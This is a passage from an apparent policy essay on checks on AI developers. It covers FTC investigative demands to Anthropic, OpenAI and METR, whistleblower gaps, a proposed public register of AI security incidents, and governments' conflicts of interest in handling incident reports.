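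These laws do little to protect the Forum's staff. SB 53 forbids an AI developer to retaliate against its own employees, which doesn't cover people who work for the Forum. A Forum employee who learned that a member was hiding a dangerous result would have to rely on more general laws or the Forum's own policies. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting anyone who learns of a catastrophic risk through work for a developer or its industry body.

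### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Investigators can demand records even if no one inside the company speaks up. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation into the harm AI could do to consumers. The investigation includes Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

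On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it hadn't announced formal action against either company.

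Such a demand can require existing documents, written answers and testimony under oath. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it. The demand largely solves the problem of unknown tests, because an investigator can ask for records of every incident without already knowing which incidents occurred. The FTC could probably send a demand to the Forum too, and the confidentiality terms of the members' sharing agreement wouldn't normally justify a refusal. Curi's source said that outside AI organisations would get demands later, but didn't name them.

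A company can still withhold genuine communications with its lawyers, so it has a reason to let lawyers run its internal investigations. It also can't hand over results from tests it never ran. The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices, mostly after they happen. A company that says nothing about a model nobody outside the company has used may not have deceived any consumers.

The public may learn little unless the FTC brings a case, because the agency generally has to keep what it collects confidential. Including METR could also lead evaluators to write more guarded reports, in case investigators later read their notes. But there is good reason to include METR, because an evaluator that the companies invited in may hold evidence they would rather not produce.

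### A public register of incidents

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that are good at hacking. The body would also keep a register of significant security incidents, which the scientists said should eventually be public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

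Unlike confidential reports, a public register would let anyone compare what a company or the Forum had said with the incidents on record, much as economists used emissions data to test the claims made for Responsible Care. Journalists could also see if one developer had registered no incidents when nearly every other developer had, and ask it why.

But a register contains only the incidents that people report, so a company that never reports will look safer than one that does. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, as would letting victims and independent researchers submit incidents. California's law already lets members of the public report incidents to the state's emergency office. The word "eventually" also matters, because a register that opens in ten years won't help anyone decide whether to use a model now.

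Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not threats to human existence. He may be right, but engineers learn from other people's failures, so his view is a weak argument against a register. It is a better argument against some of the letter's other demands, such as initially cutting frontier models off from outside networks.

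The US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. But neither government currently gets the information it would need for this from its own leading AI companies, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*.

### Governments have conflicts too

Under most of these checks, a government receives the information first, and governments have reasons to play down a danger. They collect taxes from their countries' AI companies, buy their products and want them to succeed. The US Department of War uses commercial AI models, and one of its senior officials is designing the process by which companies will report incidents. If an incident involved a model the department relied on, the department would have a reason unrelated to protecting the public to keep the report secret.

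The FTC, like CAISI, has conflicting public duties. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force while his agency investigates the companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. According to Infobae, Ferguson said in September, before the FTC issued the subpoenas, that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions and not acting on their own. None of this proves that the investigation is biased.

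A government can also fail to check on AI companies. CAISI has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Delo. In New York and Illinois, only the state attorney general can enforce the reporting law, so a violation may go unpunished if that office is busy or doesn't want to upset a large employer. By contrast, the US law that requires chemical plants to report their emissions lets ordinary citizens sue a plant that doesn't report.

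Civil society should therefore get some information without waiting for a government to pass it on. A short public notice within a few days could give the date, the company, the kind of system affected, whether the problem is fixed and which authority has the full report. If even that notice would help an attacker, the authority could delay it for a fixed period, say 90 days, and then publish it unless a court agrees to an extension.
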